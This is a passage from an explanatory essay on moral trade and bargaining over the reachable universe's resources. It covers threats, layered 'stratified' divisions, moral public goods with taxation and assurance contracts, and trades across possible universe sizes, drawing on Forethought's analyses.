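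The parties will also change. Even at the speed of light, settlers would need about 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies, and Ord warns that a civilisation's values could drift until its original aims fail. Galaxies that Home's founders claimed might pass to descendants who hold Expansion's view. Alien civilisations may also have claims, since our descendants could meet any that now exists within 33 billion light years. If aliens have already settled part of Home's region, Home alone bears the loss unless the groups agreed to share it.

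The parties also don't know how much they value the resources in the reachable universe. Forethought points out that two classical utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Parties who can't answer such questions can't tell a mediator how to divide the resources. A uniform split avoids this problem and is fairly easy to make, because large regions of equal volume contain much the same mixture of matter. The parties could start with equal mixtures and trade when they know more.

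The assumption that each party cares only about its own portion is the hardest to keep. A person who objects to torture also objects to it in a galaxy ten billion light years away. She could sell her claim to that galaxy on condition that nobody suffers there, but she might never find out whether the buyers complied. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) shows that people in the home galaxy can never see the farthest colonies become established.

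The size of this blind spot follows from Ord's distances. Ships travelling at a fraction *f* of the speed of light can report their arrival from 1/(1 + *f*)³ of the galaxies they can reach. This is three-quarters at a tenth of light speed, 30 per cent at half of light speed, and an eighth near light speed. Faster ships can reach more galaxies, though a larger fraction of them cannot be inspected. Any enforcement would have to travel with the settlers, like the guards in *A nightwatchman on every probe*.

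### How a small group can get most of what it wants

Forethought compares moral trade to collecting coins. A multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar has a tiny part of the world's wealth, but he could buy most of the coins because few owners care about them as much as he does. A minority could acquire most of the distant galaxies in the same way if the majority placed little value on them. Groups can also trade because they want different kinds of star system or differ in patience or attitude to risk. For example, a cautious group might give up a large region that aliens may already occupy in return for a small one near Earth.

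Groups with linear views have little to trade when they compete for the same matter, and Forethought adds that similar values can leave them even less. For example, two groups that both prize worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Some goods serve two views at once. If one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they could build societies whose members have both. Suppose these societies achieve a fraction *h* of what each group could achieve by using the same resources purely for its own ends. If the groups pool everything, each gets *h* of its maximum, while a linear group that uses only its own share *s* gets *s* of its maximum. Pooling therefore helps a linear group only if *h* is greater than *s*. Forethought doubts that such a good exists for most linear views, because each view's best use of resources is likely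 to be very specific.

How much a linear moral view obtains would then depend mainly on its starting share. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about one in 100 of the people with roughly linear preferences. The others might want to make endless copies of themselves or to collect galaxies.

The timing of the bargain also matters. Today, a modest amount of wealth would nearly satisfy many people, so they might accept a deal that leaves most of the universe to others. Once they are very rich, their remaining desires may be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy. Waiting would put few galaxies out of reach, but it could make compromise harder.

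Threats could undo these gains. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

A threat can succeed even if nobody carries it out. When the three groups bargained from their own portions, with gains weighted by share, Expansion got 73.8 points, Home 49 and Preservation 26.3. Suppose Expansion can credibly threaten to ruin Preservation's portion if the talks fail, without losing anything itself. Preservation's disagreement value then falls from 20 to 0, and the same formula gives Expansion 88.8 points, Home 61 and Preservation 10.3, which is about half of what Preservation had before the talks.

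Executed threats can do far more damage. Suppose that, on some view, resources spent on harm do 100 times as much bad as they could do good. If people spend 1 per cent of all resources carrying out threats, the harm outweighs all the good they do with the other 99 per cent. The table gives Forethought's judgements about whether trade would produce a mostly great future by the standards of several kinds of view.

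| Kind of view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, bads subtracted from goods, bads not especially heavy | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, bads subtracted from goods, bads very heavy | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Bounded, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Unbounded and linear | Uncertain, or unlikely if bads are very heavy | Unlikely, unless rivals can share the same goods |

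Forethought concludes that preventing threats is worth large sacrifices, but doubts that all the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. People who benefit from threats would have a reason to refuse it.

### Ordinary values nearby, exotic ones far away

In the three-view example, several procedures give most of Near to Home and most of Far to Expansion. *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, describes a similar pattern for the whole reachable universe. It separates mundane values, such as raising children and having friends, from exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. People can satisfy mundane values near Earth, while exotic values need a great deal of matter but no particular location.

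The result would be a set of layers. The innermost would be an Earth like ours but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people would live for centuries, redesign their bodies or move into simulated worlds. In the outermost layer, matter would be used to pursue ideals that perhaps nobody today would understand.

In the author's numerical example, nearby resources are worth 100 points and distant ones 1 point under mundane values, and the reverse under exotic values. Splitting both kinds of resources equally is worth 50.5 points to each side. The layered division, which gives nearby resources to mundane values and distant ones to exotic values, is worth 100 points to each, so the Nash bargaining solution selects it. The author still considers a layered future unlikely, because it depends on four premises.

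| Premise | Author's probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have similar weight at the time of the division | 50% |
| Mundane values remain focused on nearby resources | 45% |
| The arrangement lasts | 30% |

Multiplying these figures gives about 5 per cent. The author calls the calculation naive and expects that further thought could easily change it. The multiplication is correct only if each probability is conditional on the premises above it. The third premise looks especially doubtful if very rich people come to want thousands of copies of themselves, because they would then use up distant galaxies too, out of ordinary attachment to their own lives.

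One critic objects that the essay starts from an attractive future and then looks for reasons to expect it, when a war over values would more probably leave one side with everything. The author accepts the point about method. The critic also doubts that all values can coexist, because some people see wild nature as a place of horrific suffering, while others would find a world under complete AI management a kind of torture. The author replies that people who worry about wild animals usually care about the total amount of suffering, so they would care more about distant resources. This reply is an empirical guess, and the author concedes that it fails for sacred sites such as the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which rival believers want for incompatible purposes.

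Another commenter thinks the essay draws its line in the wrong place, and that the two groups differ in how far they look beyond their own place and time. A person with a mechanical body might care deeply about living near the real Earth, and a person with conventional values might want vast numbers of happy, recognisably human people in other galaxies. The outer region would then contain people with many competing long-term views, all wanting as much matter as possible, and the layers would not help divide it among them. Preservation has a similar problem in the three-view example, because it values both regions almost equally and has no layer of its own.

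The author also raises the moral worry that people in the inner layers would live behind barriers that hide the outer ones, and that their lives would be worse by most standards of welfare. The proposed remedy is to move them outward when they die, if they would approve on reflection. That helps them as individuals, but their way of life would then depend on keeping them ignorant.

### Goods that everyone values a little

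The layers produce gains because groups want different things. Groups can also gain by funding something they all want, even if each wants it only slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person values a galaxy of copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as a galaxy devoted to a good they all value, such as new civilisations of flourishing people, and doesn't value copies of anyone else. If they act separately, they all make copies of themselves. If they all fund the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain.

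By comparison, two people with linear views who combine their separate aims in one good can at most double what each gets. A hundredfold gain that way would require a good that was almost ideal for 100 value systems.

Forethought also gives a more detailed model in which 10 billion people have $100 trillion between them. Each person's utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is the person's own spending on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is spending on copies of themselves, and *g* is everyone's combined spending on the shared good. The last column follows from the formula.

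| | Basics | Copies | Shared good | Utility per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Everyone coordinates | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Coordination nearly doubles everyone's utility. But if everyone else contributes and one person doesn't, that person gets both benefits, for a utility of about 755. Everyone has the same incentive not to contribute, so without some form of enforcement, each person's utility falls back to 260.

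A division of resources, including the one a market produces, can be proportional and envy-free but still waste most of what it could achieve, because each party uses its share for its own projects.

The number of parties deciding also matters. If three united groups pool equal shares, the shared good is worth funding only if each group values it more than a third as much as its own projects. With a million separate owners, the threshold falls to a millionth. Treating Expansion as one party can therefore hide gains that its individual members could make by pooling with everyone else.

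Forethought favours taxation as the remedy. A government can make everyone contribute, and voters can choose which goods to fund. A minority may then pay for goods it doesn't value while the goods it does value go unfunded. If Expansion and Home voted to take 30 per cent of every holding for a good that Preservation considered worthless, Preservation's 20 points would fall to 14. The majority might even fund something that others consider harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Forethought expects these losses to be smaller than the gains because most people's values are not direct opposites. But a small group with unusual values has reason to want a limit on the tax.

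Voluntary contracts would let people who don't care about a public good avoid contributing to it. Under an assurance contract, people promise to contribute only if enough others sign. If the contract requires every signature, one eccentric person or one mistake can block it. With a lower threshold, each person is tempted to let others contribute.

Forethought calculates the odds of success for a contract that takes effect if 90 per cent of people sign. If there are 1,000 people and each values the shared good 1 per cent as much as their own projects, then in equilibrium each signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the good 0.001 per cent as much as their own projects, the contract has a 0.001 per cent chance of succeeding, even though success would give everyone $900 of value for each dollar they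 paid.

With advanced technology, people who expect such a contract might also cheat by altering their own minds so that they no longer care about the good, which would leave the organisers no reason to include them. The organisers could promise to approach everyone who had ever cared, but each side would then race to commit first. Forethought concludes that no voluntary method yet looks reliable, though methods with several rounds have had less study.

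The most speculative remedy is evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which people treat their own choices as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. Someone who funds the shared good can then expect many distant strangers to do the same. Free-riding is no longer advantageous, because it would be evidence that those strangers will free-ride too. The argument depends on a contested theory of decision-making, and Forethought's contributors disagree about how large the benefit is.

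Forethought takes the argument as a reason to spread power widely, provided that people can coordinate. If they can't, concentrating power may fund more of the shared good, because one ruler's private wants take less to satisfy than a billion people's. Concentration can fund more even when people do coordinate. Suppose ten people share 100 units of wealth, and each wants one unit for private use and would not give it up even for ten units of spending on the shared good. Together they would spend 90 units on the shared good, whereas a single ruler with the same preferences would spend 99.

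The size of any gain also depends on how people respond to prices. Forethought notes that people today tend to give a fixed fraction of their income to causes beyond themselves, however much good a dollar can do. If their descendants do the same, coordination won't increase spending on shared goods.

### Trading across possible universes

The size of the universe matters much more on some views than on others. On an aggregative view, which adds up all the good that exists, a universe with 100 times the resources matters about 100 times as much. On a rule-based view, avoiding wrongdoing matters most, and a person can do that equally well in a universe of any size.

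Suppose someone has equal credence in the two views and doesn't yet know whether the reachable universe contains 1 unit of resources or 100, with equal probability. On the rule-based view, full control of her decisions is worth 100 points in either case. On the aggregative view, value equals the resources it controls.

| Agreement | Rule-based view | Aggregative view |
|---|---|---|
| Equal influence in both universes | 50 | 25.25 |
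| Rule-based view controls the small universe and 10% of the large one | 55 | 45 |

Representatives of both views would accept the second agreement. If the universe then turned out to be small, the aggregative view would have no influence. Someone who follows this reasoning today might conclude that 20 billion galaxies is disappointing compared with what might have been possible, and that she should give aggregative views much less weight than her credence suggests.

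The conclusion becomes extreme if she once thought there was any chance of unlimited resources. The aggregative representative would give up nearly all its influence in every finite universe for more in an infinite one, however improbable that was. This looks like fanaticism, since a remote possibility decides what she should do in every ordinary case. One reply is that the trade is fair to the aggregative view because it is worth making by that view's own standards. Any unfairness would be to supporters of other views, who would have almost no say in an infinite universe. That answers the charge of unfairness, but she still has to act on a bargain that nobody made. Lloyd's objection to letting old beliefs govern a person with a "dead hand" applies even more strongly to beliefs she never held.

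The terms of such a bargain are also hard to calculate. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites a finding that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part, and says that no cosmologist has proposed an upper limit. It derives a prior for the volume *V* of a finite universe that is proportional to *V*^(−5/3). On that prior, the volume has a one in 100 chance of exceeding a given minimum by a factor of 1,000, and the average volume is infinite. If the reachable part had a similar distribution, the aggregative representative would always prefer influence in an even larger universe, so no finite trade would satisfy it.

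Communities can make a more modest version of this trade that depends on facts still unknown. Expansion could offer Home extra galaxies now in return for most of whatever becomes reachable if dark energy fades. Home's members, who care mostly about Near, would probably accept. The two groups would have to agree in advance on which measurements would show whether dark energy is fading, and both would have a reason to pay for the research.
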